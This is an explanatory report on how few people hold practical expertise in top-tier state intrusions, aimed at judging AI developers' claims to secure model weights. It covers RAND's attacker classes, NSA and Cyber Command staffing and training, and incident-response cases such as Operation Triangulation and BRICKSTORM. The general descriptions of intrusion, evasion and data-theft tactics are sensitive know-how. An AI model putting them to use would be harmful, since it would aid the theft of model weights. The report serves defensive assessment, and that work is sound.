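# Who has hands-on expertise in top-tier state hacking, and how few they are

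## What a top-tier state intrusion is and what one must know to carry it out

In a state intrusion, a government's intelligence service or armed forces break into someone else's computer systems, usually to copy information and sometimes to damage what the systems control. Many governments run such operations, but only a handful of institutions can break into a target that has prepared for the attempt, stay inside for a long time and take what they came for without the owner noticing. These institutions are the top-tier state attackers, and intrusion tradecraft is the practical knowledge their staff use to do this.

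Companies that develop advanced AI are a plausible target because they hold model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without paying for the training and without the developer's restrictions on its use. If a developer announces that its weights are safe from the most capable states, a regulator, a customer or the company's own board will want someone to judge the claim. That assessor may hire a red team, which tests a system by attacking it as a real adversary would, and may also consult incident responders, who investigate break-ins and remove intruders. Judging the claim depends on knowing what a top-tier state would try, and most people who know this from practice learned it in classified work.

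### Classes of attack and levels of defence

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, provides the common vocabulary for such claims. It sorts attacking operations into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and defences into five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each security level should stop operations in the class with the same number. A later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), reprints the definitions and extends the scheme from weights to research ideas.

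| Class of operation | Comparable to | Time and budget | Starting position | Matching defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days, up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access | SL1 can likely thwart them |
| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable security professional | Several weeks, up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure | SL2 can likely thwart most of them |
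| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with fewer resources | Several months, up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, or an insider's own access | SL3 can likely thwart them |
| OC4, standard operations by leading institutions | 100 people from several professions | A year, up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources | SL4 can likely thwart most of them |
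| OC5, top-priority operations by the top institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years, up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access developed over decades | SL5 could plausibly claim to thwart most of them |

The budget in each row is for one operation, so an OC5 operation has 1,000 people working for years on a single target with up to $1 billion. Their fields include cybersecurity, human intelligence, and physical operations. They also have resources that only a state can supply, such as legal cover and the interception of communications networks. OC5 covers the few operations that the most capable states give the highest priority.

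OC4 operations are the same institutions' ordinary work. RAND estimates that a top nation can run more than 100 of them a year, which is consistent with a *Washington Post* report it cites that American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011. An OC5 operation has ten times the staff and a hundred times the budget, and a top nation can run only a few a year. A developer that claims to withstand "nation states" could mean either class, but withstanding OC5 is a much stronger claim. The classes describe operations, not organisations, so a state that could mount an OC5 operation has no reason to do so where an OC4 operation would succeed.

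The definitions of the security levels grow more cautious towards the top, and SL5 requires only a plausible claim to stop most attacks. In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable and expected developers to need help from the national security community to reach it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) uses the OC5 figures of 1,000 people and $1 billion as the threat to plan for. It is a preliminary draft from a non-profit task force that includes security staff of leading AI developers. Its goal is to give developers the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

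The 2024 study behind the scale draws on published evidence and interviews with 32 experts (31 in its conclusion). Eight were senior information security staff at frontier AI companies, and six held other senior posts there. Six were government national security personnel who specialise in information security, six were prominent figures in the security industry, four were independent AI experts with earlier experience at frontier developers, and two were specialists in insider threats. RAND used their advice to define the five classes as thresholds along a continuum, so the scale's round numbers are best read as orders of magnitude.

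The study then lists 38 attack vectors, meaning techniques that bring an attacker closer to the weights, in nine categories. It included a vector if there was a record of its use in a real attack, or if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely. For a small number of advanced state techniques, it accepted the testimony of several experts without public evidence. The experts also helped score, from 1 to 5, how feasible each vector would be for each class of attacker against an average technology company with ordinary protections. Most of them commented on fewer than half of the vectors, and the published scores roughly represent the middle of their opinions. The study rated eight vectors as likely infeasible for OC1 to OC3 and feasible only for OC4 or OC5.

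The top of the scale therefore has the least support. Government specialists made up fewer than a fifth of the interviewees, although some of the others may have held such jobs earlier, and the experts agreed less about OC4 and OC5 than about weaker attackers. Collecting more known cases would not settle the matter, because they would still understate what such states do. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

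### Five kinds of expertise

The nine categories of attack are unauthorised code, stolen credentials, two sorts of failure in access control, weaknesses particular to AI systems, unusual access to data or networks, physical entry, suppliers, and human intelligence. No single trade covers them all, and the expertise behind a large intrusion falls into roughly five kinds. A person can be outstanding in one while knowing little of the others.

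Finding flaws and writing exploits is the kind of expertise outsiders usually think of. A zero-day is a software flaw that the maker does not yet know of or has not yet fixed, and an exploit is code that turns a flaw into access or control. Some flaws exist only in one target's own systems. Flaws in products that almost everyone uses are harder to find, but a state can use them in many operations, so each further use costs little once the research is done. However, a defender who notices an attack may report the flaw, and the fix then makes it useless for every other operation. The price of developing one exploit is therefore a poor guide to what a single attack costs a state that keeps a stock of them.

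Other specialists build implants and infrastructure. An implant is software or hardware left in a target system to keep access, and it has to work reliably on a machine whose owner may be looking for it. The infrastructure is the servers and communication links through which attackers send instructions and receive stolen data. Max Smeets, a researcher at ETH Zurich who studies state cyber forces, says in the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Max Smeets on Barriers to Cyberweapons* that its quality varies widely. Crude attackers send their commands in plain text that any defender can read, while careful ones have even routed them through satellites. A mistake in this infrastructure can let defenders watch the whole operation.

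An operator is a person who works hands-on inside a target's network during an intrusion. The initial exploit may have given access to one machine with an ordinary user's rights. The operator then has to gain further rights, find the valuable data and get them out, while judging at each step what the defenders can see. Much of this relies on known flaws or on administrative tools already in the network. Getting the data out is unusually difficult when the target is a frontier model's weights, because they take up terabytes, and copying them is easier to notice or prevent than stealing a short document.

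A state can also get access by bribing or blackmailing an employee, placing its own candidate in a job, entering a building, picking up the faint emissions of electronic equipment, or tampering with a product before the customer receives it. These methods require recruiters of human sources, hardware and radio engineers, and people who understand how companies buy things. In 2025, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts about the theft of research ideas from AI developers, and the experts ranked human intelligence as the top threat. The ranking may not apply to the theft of model weights, because an employee can memorize an idea but not the weights, though a recruited insider can help steal either.

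Planning, target research and staying hidden tie the other work together. Smeets often cites Rob Joyce, who once led Tailored Access Operations, the hacking unit of the US National Security Agency (NSA). Joyce held that success depends above all on knowing the adversary's network better than the adversary does. An attacker with that knowledge often doesn't need a zero-day. Smeets adds that agencies such as the NSA choose the easiest technique that will work and save better ones until they need them. To choose well, they need an accurate picture of the defender beforehand.

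Stuxnet, the sabotage of Iranian nuclear centrifuges that came to light in 2010, shows how far such preparation can go. The United States and Israel allegedly carried it out. By Smeets's account, the attackers mapped the plant at Natanz and built a replica of its equipment using centrifuges from Gaddafi's Libya, on which they repeatedly tested their code. They needed nuclear scientists as well as programmers. They also made the damage look random, so the Iranians took it for ordinary failure and dismissed some of their own staff.

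### Why people are the hardest part to obtain

*Building a Cyber Force Is Even Harder Than You Thought* (Smeets, 2022) counted more than 40 states that had publicly established a military cyber command and at least a dozen more that were planning one. Yet only a few nations carry out the most significant operations, according to *Why States Struggle to Develop a Military Cyber-Force* (Carnegie Endowment, 2022), the notice for a talk by Smeets. His book *No Shortcuts* tries to explain that gap. It divides what a cyber force needs into people, exploits, tools, infrastructure and organisational structure. Smeets puts people first. He thinks exploits are perhaps the least important, because most operations, particularly military ones, use flaws that the product's maker already knows about.

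Smeets says a force needs developers and operators, and also lawyers, strategists and staff who select and study targets. A government can buy tools and build servers, but it cannot acquire experienced people in the same way. Some states assume that a six-week course will produce an operator, while others have concluded that training takes at least a year. Smeets doubts that anyone has a good curriculum, since many of the best hackers learned by playing with computers as children and going to hacker camps, with no thought of a job. Hacking also rewards people who do the unexpected, while armed forces prefer predictable procedure. If a command is allowed to act only in wartime, its staff have little real work to learn from and little reason to stay.

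All this is tacit knowledge, skill that people learn by doing and by working beside others, and that documents do not fully pass on. It also fades, so a unit that carried out a difficult operation may be unable to repeat it ten years later, even with the same members. Practice on a cyber range, an artificial network built for training, helps only partly. Smeets told Hear This Idea that any range imitates a real network imperfectly, and that many European ranges cost a few million, against about a billion for one the US Army was building. He says years of work against live networks in Ukraine have given Russian units an advantage that exercises do not provide.

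Hackers can acquire an exploit in an afternoon without acquiring the judgement about where and how to use it. In 2017 North Korean hackers released WannaCry, a program that locked computers around the world and demanded payment. It spread so widely because it used a top-tier exploit that had leaked from American intelligence. The attack did real damage, but Smeets notes that it earned very little money because the North Koreans' own development work was poor.

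Smeets's argument applies only partly to the theft of weights, for two reasons. First, he writes mainly about military commands that want to disrupt or destroy something, whereas stealing weights is espionage, which intelligence services practise every day. Second, his low ranking of exploits reflects operations in general, whose targets are often poorly defended. A developer near SL4 will have closed most of the easy ways in, and RAND assumes that attackers at that level hold large numbers of zero-days, so exploits matter more there. His case for the importance of people still holds, since somebody has to find the flaws and decide when one is worth using.

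### Secret technique or scale

People who know the field describe the top tier in two ways. One emphasizes secret techniques. The definition of OC5 includes expertise years ahead of public knowledge, and RAND cites cases where states developed new kinds of attack years or decades before anyone else discovered them. RAND also expects that there are methods security experts outside those states have not yet imagined.

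The other account, The Record's *Around the world with the NSA's cyber chief*, reports remarks that Joyce made at the Aspen Cyber Summit while he was director of the NSA's Cybersecurity Directorate. He said that almost every nation now had a programme for breaking into computers, and that scale usually separated the top programmes from the bottom ones. A large programme can pursue more targets at once and keep more people on each. Joyce allowed for exceptions, since some small actors are highly sophisticated but confine themselves to a narrow national interest.

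It matters a good deal to an assessor whether top-tier state intrusions succeed mainly through scale or through secret technique. If it is mainly scale, a capable private tester can work out what to expect from familiar attacks by assuming more people, more time and several routes tried together. If it is secret technique, that reasoning will miss the attack that succeeds, and only someone who has worked inside an institution that carries out such intrusions could have warned of it.

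Joyce's word carries weight because he had run such operations himself. But he was comparing whole national programmes, whose work is mostly routine, and a serving official speaking in public would be unlikely to describe secret methods even if they were decisive. His comments on China also suggest that the two accounts overlap. He said that China's numbers far exceed those of the rest of the world combined, and that with a resource base that large "the elite in that group really are elite." A big enough workforce will contain a few exceptional people, and a rich programme can afford to let them spend years on one problem. A secret technique also doesn't have to be complicated. Smeets compares attackers with magicians: the one who invents a trick is better than the one who copies it, though both make the same movements. On the public evidence, scale explains most of what leading states do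 from day to day. For the rare OC5 operation, the testimony behind the 2024 study points to methods that outsiders have not seen and cannot count.

Secrecy also divides the knowledge among the people who hold it. Under compartmentation, cleared staff see only the secrets their own task requires, so that one spy or careless employee can give away only a part. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend the same principle to AI developers, so that fewer people have complete knowledge. Inside an intelligence agency, it can mean that the person who wrote an exploit never learns which network it opened, and that an operator uses an implant without knowing how it was built. Few of the 1,000 people in an OC5 operation would see the whole of it. Someone who spent ten years building implants for such an agency can speak from experience about implants, but may know little more than an informed outsider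 about how the same agency recruits an engineer inside a company.

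## Intelligence agencies and military cyber commands

Intelligence agencies carry out state intrusions, as do military cyber commands, which also spend much of their effort defending their own networks. In the United States the two overlap, since one general heads both the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command, and both are headquartered at Fort Meade, Maryland. Leaks, audits for Congress and accounts from former staff have made these two the best documented bodies of their kind, though much about them remains secret.

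### Tailored Access Operations

Much of the NSA intercepts communications as they travel, whereas Tailored Access Operations (TAO), the hacking unit that Joyce once led, takes information directly from the machines that hold it. Teresa Shea, then the unit's chief, told an internal newsletter in 2006 that TAO had access to more than 258 sets of targets in 89 countries, including Russian and Chinese government bodies. She said her biggest difficulty as a manager was keeping skilled staff, because other employers wanted them. The Intercept's *Getting the ‘Ungettable’ Intelligence* (2019) reproduces the interview.

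The unit grew from several hundred people to over 2,000 before a reorganisation about ten years ago, according to The Record's *NSA to host a hacker reunion in bid to rebuild secretive unit* (August 2026). The NSA keeps the exact number secret, and the article does not give a source for the estimate or the years it covers. The Record traces the unit to the early 1990s, but Infobae's *La Agencia de Seguridad Nacional de Estados Unidos inicia una histórica reestructuración* (2026), a Spanish version of a *Washington Post* report, gives 1997 as the founding year.

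By this rough figure, a single OC5 operation with RAND's 1,000 people would have needed nearly half of TAO's staff, unless many of those people came from other parts of the government. So RAND's judgement that a top nation can run only a few such operations a year looks reasonable.

In 2016 an agency-wide reorganisation called NSA21 ended TAO as a separate office. The NSA renamed it Computer Network Operations and spread its members across the agency. A former employee complains in The Record's *NSA revives 'Tailored Access Operations' name for elite hacking unit* that TAO had been bringing its developers closer to the operators who use their tools, and that NSA21 pushed them apart. The agency restored the old name at the start of July 2026. Tim Kosiba, a former TAO technical director who became the NSA's deputy director in January, led the change. A new building at Fort Meade is meant to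 bring developers and operators together again. Some former staff believe this will speed up operations against networks that are hard to enter, but it is too early for public evidence.

The old name came back after a year in which the NSA lost about 2,100 people, or 8 percent of its workforce, as the Trump administration cut the federal government in 2025. A former official told The Record that employees in the "low dozens" left the hacking unit. If the unit still had about 2,000 people, that would be one or two percent, so the cuts may have affected it less than the agency as a whole, though this comparison relies on an old headcount and one anonymous person's estimate. The departures could also do more harm than the percentage suggests if the people who left were experienced, and the unit's heavy workload already gave it higher turnover than the rest of the NSA.

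The NSA planned to bring back potentially hundreds of former members for a reunion at the end of August 2026, where they would tour the new building and Kosiba would ask them to rejoin. The agency has a practical reason to prefer people who have done the work before, because TAO's security screening has traditionally been stricter than the NSA's ordinary top-secret vetting, and current and former hackers say that certifying an operator can take more than a year. That level of certification only allows a person to operate without someone else in charge. One former employee was confident of certifying again in under a year but did not intend to return.

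Some of the people the NSA hopes to rehire still work at Fort Meade as contractors. They often hold active clearances, but certain projects are open only to government employees. Someone who leaves government employment can therefore end up no longer working on operations, even if they keep the same clearance and work on the same campus.

The number of people who rejoined after the reunion is not public. In September General Joshua Rudd, who heads the NSA and Cyber Command, told staff that he was reorganising the whole agency into five mission centres. *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'* (Matishak, 2026) lists them as China, cybersecurity, artificial intelligence, combat support and global intelligence. Officials expect TAO to come under global intelligence and want the new centres fully operating by January 2027. Infobae reports that a former official told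 the *Post* that TAO would receive a significant budget increase from 1 October.

The recruiting problem had not gone away. Another former official told the *Post* that the NSA's leaders were "begging people to come back, especially leaders," according to The Daily Beast's *Trump’s Spy Agency ‘Begging’ Ex-Staff to Return Amid Massive Overhaul*. The official was talking about the agency in general, so we can't infer from the remark how short of operators TAO is. Paul Nakasone, a former NSA director, thought the overhaul was probably necessary but warned that it would depend on good execution and on a workforce under growing retirement pressure, according to Otto (2026), in *Former NSA chief Nakasone says agency overhaul is ‘probably needed’*.

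### How the US military trains an operator

US Cyber Command directs the American military's operations in computer networks. The Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps recruit its military personnel and give them their initial training. The command then assigns them to work roles and sets the standard for each role. It calls its operators Interactive On-Net Operators, or IONs.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how the services train and retain these operators. Its report, *Military Cyber Personnel* (2022), describes the training in unusual detail for an official source. A recruit first completes basic military training and then a career-field course, which may last a few weeks or several months. ION training follows. It consists of a series of demanding courses and then certification, and takes between one and nearly three years.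 An Air Force officer who goes straight through needs about three years of training in all, including six to nine months of general cyber warfare instruction. An enlisted member of the Air Force may first spend three years in a cyber unit.

Officials from the Army, Air Force and Marine Corps estimated that ION training costs $220,000 to $500,000 per person, excluding travel. GAO could not check the estimates independently because the price changes with the training contract and the number of students. The length of the training supports Smeets's doubts about states that expect to produce an operator with a six-week course.

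After all this expense, the services differed in how long they required a new operator to stay:

| Service | Active duty required after ION training, as of 2022 |
|---|---|
| Navy | 3 years |
| Air Force | 3 years |
| Army | About 1.9 years for officers and 2.4 for enlisted soldiers, by GAO's estimate from general rules |
| Marine Corps | No additional requirement |

The Navy and Air Force considered three years enough for about one assignment. The Army had trouble enforcing even its general rules, partly because its regulations did not list the ION course and the course varied in length. Army officials told GAO that some officers attended a year-long course costing hundreds of thousands of dollars and left the military soon after they certified. Such officers have the certificate but little or no experience of real operations, and on a CV they could look much like someone who had spent three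 years inside foreign networks.

GAO also found that the Army, Air Force and Marine Corps could not tell whether they were short of operators, because they recorded staffing by career field, while Cyber Command fills its teams by work role. Someone who writes tools for the command may come from the Air Force's programming field or its engineering field, and one career field can supply several roles. Most Army, Navy and Air Force cyber fields had at least 80 percent of their authorised staff, but four of the six in the Marine Corps had fallen below that by 2021. A field could meet that level and still have a severe shortage in one role.

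The services have since acted on all six of the audit's recommendations. The Marine Corps set an obligation for ION training in January 2023. The Army followed for officers that August and for enlisted soldiers by February 2024. By April 2025, all three services had shown GAO that they could track people by work role. The Pentagon should therefore have a better count of its operators now, but it has not published one that reflects these changes.

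Certification is only the start of an operator's career. Cyber Command grades people as basic, senior or master, and since 1 October 2026 the Pentagon has tied a new system of extra pay to those grades. Lawrence (2026), in *Pentagon averts cyber pay cuts — for now — with one-year C-MIP ‘transition plan’*, lists the five roles that qualify. Besides operators, they are exploitation analysts, who study the target's network and look for ways through it; capabilities developers, who write the tools; and host analysts and network analysts, who examine machines and network traffic, chiefly to find intruders in the military's own systems.

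Only a "small group" of soldiers, who work most directly on hacking missions, have reached master level, according to a Bloomberg report carried in NDTV's *Team Trump Faces Backlash After US Hackers Face $1,000 Monthly Pay Cut*. Their pay was to rise by as much as $3,500 a month, while some people at the basic level stood to lose $1,000 a month. After complaints from the ranks, the Pentagon let staff keep the higher of their old and new payments for a year. It also said that more than 21 percent of the Cyber Mission Force, US Cyber Command's main body of operational teams, had earned higher qualifications since June, but it withheld a breakdown for security reasons. Some of that rapid increase probably reflects formal recognition of skills people already had, so it isn't reliable evidence of a sudden growth in expertise.

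The pay system is part of a larger reform called Cyber Command 2.0. The Hans India's *Pentagon sells 'Cyber Command 2.0' overhaul* reports that officials at a Senate hearing in January 2026 acknowledged duplicated training, uncompetitive pay and a pace of operations that wears people down. Katherine Sutton, the Pentagon's senior official for cyber policy, wants to replace a system that produces generalists with one in which people specialise throughout their careers. In MeriTalk's *Sutton*, she named specialities such as cloud infrastructure, artificial intelligence and firmware, the software built into hardware. All three matter to a company guarding model weights. But the Pentagon announced the reform only in November 2025, so few people can yet have built a career under it.

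### What the American count of 61,000 people includes

GAO's *DOD Cyberspace Operations* (2025) has the largest official number in this field. GAO counted 434 Department of Defense organisations that conduct cyberspace operations, with 60,763 military and civilian staff and 9,501 contractors, but not all of these people are hackers. Almost all the data describe the end of 2024.

The Pentagon uses "cyberspace operations" much more broadly, to cover offensive missions, defence against particular threats, and the everyday work of building, running and securing its own networks. GAO counted everybody assigned to a unit that exists for any of these purposes, whatever the person's job. It left out people who do this work in other kinds of unit because the Pentagon had no reliable way to identify them. The Navy alone had over 3,000 positions for such work aboard ships.

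| Part of the count | Organisations | Military and civilian staff | Contractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units aligned with Cyber Command | 81 | 14,542 | 6,285 |
| Units that the services keep for themselves | 330 | 45,442 | 1,189 |
| All organisations in the count, including smaller groups | 434 | 60,763 | 9,501 |

GAO's total includes many people who are not attackers. Of the 22,363 people in the Air Force's own cyber units, 20,046 belong to communications squadrons, which run and protect military networks. Those squadrons make up a third of GAO's total. Their work is necessary and takes real skill, but most of their members have no reason to learn how to move unseen through a foreign network.

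Cyber Command's 14,542 is a better starting point, though its units also mix all three kinds of work. GAO published no figure for certified operators among them. The count also can't be used to estimate the size of TAO, because GAO counted units for military cyberspace operations, not the NSA's intelligence staff. The audit does give an official upper limit for one part of the American effort, and a later estimate of how many people have top-tier expertise has to start well below it.

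### Britain, Israel, China and Russia

Figures for other countries are less detailed, and some are little better than guesses.

| Body | Public figure | Standing of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency | About 7,000 staff in the early 2020s | Official |
| National Cyber Force, Britain | Several hundred in 2020, with a plan for about 3,000 | Reported |
| Unit 8200, Israel | About 5,000 | Reported |
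| Unit 61398 of the Chinese army | Hundreds, perhaps thousands, in 2013 | Guessed from its premises |
| Ministry of State Security, China | No reliable figure for its hackers | Unknown |
| GRU, FSB and SVR, Russia | No reliable figure for their hackers | Unknown |

The annual reports of the British Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee include staff numbers for GCHQ. These figures cover everyone from mathematicians and linguists to administrators, and include the National Cyber Security Centre, which helps defend British networks. The National Cyber Force carries out offensive operations and brings together people from GCHQ, the armed forces, the foreign intelligence service MI6 and the government's defence laboratory, so adding its staff to GCHQ's could count some people twice. The press reported a target of 3,000 staff when the government announced the force in November 2020,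 but a target is weak evidence of how many operators the force has trained.

Unit 8200 belongs to Israeli military intelligence. The army does not publish its size, and the usual press estimate includes many kinds of interception and analysis staff as well as hackers. Many members are conscripts the unit picks in their late teens. Training can take a long time (for an American operator, it can take as long as most of an Israeli conscript's normal term), so the unit asks people on its longer technical courses to commit to extra years. Young veterans still regularly leave for private companies. They share a reputation, though their work in the unit may have ranged from developing exploits to translating intercepted calls.

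In China, both the armed forces and the Ministry of State Security, the civilian intelligence service, run hacking operations. American indictments have linked separate hacking campaigns to the ministry's regional offices in Tianjin and Hainan. The ministry also uses private contractors, so even an accurate count of its officers would miss many of the people who do its hacking. The armed forces moved much of their network warfare into a Strategic Support Force at the end of 2015. In April 2024 they dissolved it and created a separate Cyberspace Force. The number of operators in the new force is not public.

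The estimate for Unit 61398 is old and indirect. *APT1*, a report by the American security company Mandiant (2013), bases it partly on the floor space of a twelve-storey building in Shanghai. In 2023 Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, told Congress that Chinese hackers would outnumber the bureau's cyber staff by at least 50 to 1 even if all of those staff worked only on China. He was defending his budget and did not explain whom he was counting. Joyce's remark that China has more hackers than the rest of the world combined has the same weakness. Both men had access to secret intelligence, so their agreement is good evidence that China's hacking workforce is very large, but it does not show how many of its members could carry out an OC5 operation.

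Russia divides the work among three services: the GRU (military intelligence), the FSB (internal security, but also spying abroad) and the SVR (foreign intelligence). In 2020 investigators found that attackers had hidden code in an update to SolarWinds' network management software. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said in a 2021 television interview that certainly more than 1,000 engineers had worked on the attack, which the American and British governments later attributed to the SVR. His figure is the best-known number connected with any of the three services, but it is a guess. Smith inferred it from what Microsoft had seen, and nobody can tell from finished code whether many people wrote it quickly or a few took years. His number equals RAND's for OC5, but it is too speculative to confirm it.

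An agency's size is also a poor guide to its skill. In 2023 the US Justice Department said a unit in the FSB's Centre 16 had used versions of an implant called Snake for nearly twenty years to steal documents from systems in at least 50 countries. Keeping an implant useful for that long takes careful maintenance and continuity of staff. A much larger service with constant turnover might struggle to do the same.

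### Division of labour

An American indictment from July 2018 gives one of the clearest public accounts of how such a unit divides its work. The Justice Department charged twelve GRU officers over the theft of documents from the Democratic Party and Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign. According to the indictment, one department of the GRU's Unit 26165 developed and managed malicious software, while another sent deceptive emails to chosen targets. Individual officers researched victims, wrote the emails, customised an implant or monitored the computers running it. The indictment also alleges that another unit, 74455, helped release the stolen documents, and that one of its departments managed computer infrastructure. No court has tested these allegations at trial.

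American agencies also separate these jobs. According to *Tim Kosiba Named NSA Deputy Director* (Edwards, 2026), Kosiba's official career history includes a post in a Requirements and Targeting Office inside TAO. An office with that name would deal with what the government wants to know and where to look for it, before any operator enters a network.

The Pentagon can assign tools and operations to separate offices. TechRadar's *The Pentagon has a covert tech sabotage agency*, which summarises a Politico investigation, describes a Technology Support Office that began work in April 2026. The office obtains tools for sabotaging foreign technology and makes them available to other parts of the Pentagon, but has no power to launch operations itself.

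The NSA also divides the work by region. Its centre in Georgia oversees cyber operations concerning the Middle East, according to CNN's *NSA outage hits key facility for Middle East intel operations* (2026). In November 2026, a computer failure at the agency, which officials said was not an attack, forced staff there to use backup systems instead of its internal classified network to reach colleagues in the region. Many of the agency's other networks were unaffected because they were so old and so strictly compartmented.

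Other staff support operations without taking part in them, including lawyers, linguists, instructors, security officers, budget staff and technicians who keep the agency's own machines running. GAO found 3,390 people in 70 organisations that provide funding, personnel management, policy and training for the Pentagon's cyber units. They were in addition to the 60,763, which already included the units' own support staff. Some support jobs, particularly training and legal review, may give a person a good understanding of how operations work, but most would not prepare someone to predict what an attacker would do next inside an AI developer's network.

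Even people who work directly on targets may see only a small part of the result. Before the TAO reunion, hundreds of former hackers, developers and analysts joined a private group chat, where they swapped jokes and carefully vague memories of past operations. "You're talking to over 250 people and 10 of them get it," one member told The Record. That was a remark about the chat, not a measurement, but compartmentation would have that effect.

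Technical directors probably have the widest view, along with people who led operations from the choice of target to the collection of data and people who moved between writing tools and using them. Moving between those two jobs may have become harder at the NSA after 2016, if NSA21 separated developers from operators as its critics say. Someone who served in TAO before then may have had a better chance to learn both jobs than someone who joined later and stayed just as long.

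## Incident-response firms and the security teams of large technology companies

Outside government, the people who investigate state intrusions know them best. Companies that find an intruder in their network often hire an incident-response firm. Threat-intelligence teams at the largest technology and security companies compare the findings from many such cases and follow the same attackers for years. Investigators handle the attackers' tools and can study many of their decisions, but they have to guess at the planning beforehand and learn nothing from intrusions that nobody noticed.

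### Which firms see state intrusions

Only a few companies deal with state attackers regularly. Google owns Mandiant, whose consultants investigate break-ins around the world. Google's research team, the Google Threat Intelligence Group, uses their findings to track attackers. Microsoft can see attacks on its customers' Windows computers, email accounts and cloud services. CrowdStrike sells security software that runs on customers' machines and also sends responders to investigate break-ins. Volexity is a much smaller American firm known for investigating espionage. The Russian firm Kaspersky has many customers in countries where American security companies have few, and it has exposed operations widely attributed to the United States.

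Mandiant's annual report on its caseload, *M-Trends 2026* (2026), draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations during 2025, about a year's work for 250 full-time staff. Much of this work had nothing to do with states. According to the shorter online edition, *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), 41 percent of the attacker groups Mandiant observed in 2025 were financially motivated. Espionage groups made up 16 percent, up from 8 percent in 2024.

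These are shares of groups, not of investigations, so they can't be used to count how many investigations concerned a state. If espionage took the same share of the hours, that would be about 80,000 hours, or 40 people working full time. The true figure could be higher, because a spy who has been inside a network for a year is harder to trace than a criminal who demands a ransom in the first week.

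The time before discovery varies a great deal with the kind of attacker:

| Cases | Time before discovery |
|---|---|
| All Mandiant investigations in 2025 | 14 days (median) |
| The victim found the intruder | 9 days (median) |
| Someone outside told the victim | 25 days (median) |
| The attacker told the victim, usually in a ransom note | 7 days (median) |
| Espionage | 122 days (median) |
| BRICKSTORM, a campaign with suspected links to China | 393 days (average) |

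The last figure, from *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025), is an average, which a few very long cases can raise, so it is not directly comparable with the medians. Even so, some state attackers clearly stay inside far longer than the typical intruder. This matters to AI developers because high-tech companies accounted for 17 percent of Mandiant's investigations in 2025, more than any other sector.

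The big firms often track the same people under different names. Google uses the name UNC5221 for the main group behind BRICKSTORM. Volexity tracks a group it calls VerdantBamboo, which it told The Hacker News (2026) overlaps with UNC5221, Microsoft's Clay Typhoon and CrowdStrike's Warp Panda. Each firm defines a group by the cases it has seen, so the names may not cover exactly the same attackers. A threat-intelligence team also knows of more campaigns than its own company's responders have investigated. Google's team began tracking 83 campaigns in 2025, and only 35 of them included incidents that Mandiant had worked on.

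### From the first sign to removal

Two cases illustrate what incident responders do and what they learn. In Operation Triangulation, attackers took control of iPhones by sending messages that infected the phone without any action by its owner. Kaspersky (2023) discovered the campaign because the attackers had targeted dozens of its own employees. In the second case, attackers hid an implant called BRICKSTORM at American law firms, software providers and other technology companies. Mandiant has been responding to these intrusions since March 2025, and Google attributes them to UNC5221 and closely related groups.

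Early in 2023, Kaspersky's monitoring system detected unusual traffic from iPhones on the Wi-Fi network at its Moscow headquarters. Kaspersky later reported that the phones contacted Apple's messaging servers, downloaded a few kilobytes and then exchanged data with a series of other servers. The traffic stopped when a phone restarted. According to Security Affairs' *Operation Triangulation*, the campaign had begun by 2019, about four years before Kaspersky noticed it. Investigators who follow up many such alerts, most of them harmless, learn which oddities deserve attention and what even a careful attacker finds hard to hide.

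**Collecting traces.** Kaspersky's investigators had the phones but could not copy their full contents, because the available tools did not work on newer models, so they examined backups instead. Since the attackers might be listening through the phones' microphones and reading the staff's email, the investigators met in person with their phones in airplane mode, sometimes inside bags that block radio signals. The backups contained no exploit or implant, but they did contain records of data use by a program that Apple had retired years earlier and that should not have been running. Kaspersky used this clue to write a tool that could check any phone's backup for signs of infection.

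The BRICKSTORM attackers also made traces hard to collect by putting their implant on firewalls and similar network devices, which cannot run ordinary security software and which companies often forget to monitor. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, adds that such devices have little storage, so investigators may find hardly anything on them. In several cases the attackers had already deleted the implant, and Mandiant found it only in old backups. Responders learn from such work which records survive and where attackers expect nobody to look.

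**Reconstructing the path.** Investigators next put the traces in order and try to recover the tools. Kaspersky first tried to catch the malicious message on a spare Mac, but this failed and the team never found out why. It then routed the traffic of previously infected phones through its own server and waited for the attackers to return. When they did, the investigators altered the attackers' code on its way to the phone so that they could read its encrypted communications. One component erased the malicious message after infection, and its deletion instructions showed which type of attachment to look for. The investigators got hold of that attachment by interfering with its download, which kept it from running and deleting itself.

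After several months, Kaspersky had four zero-days, two programs that checked a victim before the attack went further, and the implant with its additional modules. An investigator who takes apart such a complete set of tools learns a good deal of what its developers know. The two checking programs, for example, are evidence of how careful the attackers were about exposing their best work.

Responders to BRICKSTORM often could not establish how the attackers had got in. The average intrusion had lasted longer than victims kept their logs (90 days is a standard period), and the attackers had tools for erasing their tracks. Mandiant established the use of a zero-day in at least one case. Its statistics on how attackers get in have the same gap, since they cover only investigations that identified the entry point. Responders learned more about what the attackers did later. The attackers logged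 in with valid passwords, read the email of developers and system administrators, and downloaded source code. They also copied entire servers and took passwords from the copies without switching them on, so the security software on those servers could not raise an alarm. Such evidence shows responders how operators weigh risks once they are inside, but not knowing how they got in is a serious limitation for anyone judging whether an AI developer can keep such attackers out.

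To link a case to earlier ones, analysts compare code, servers, targets and working hours. Yoder and colleagues found no BRICKSTORM sample or control address that the attackers had used against more than one victim, so analysts had to rely on patterns of behaviour. The attackers were mostly active between 01:00 and 10:00 UTC, or 9 a.m. to 6 p.m. in Beijing. That fits Google's suspicion, but working hours are easy to fake.

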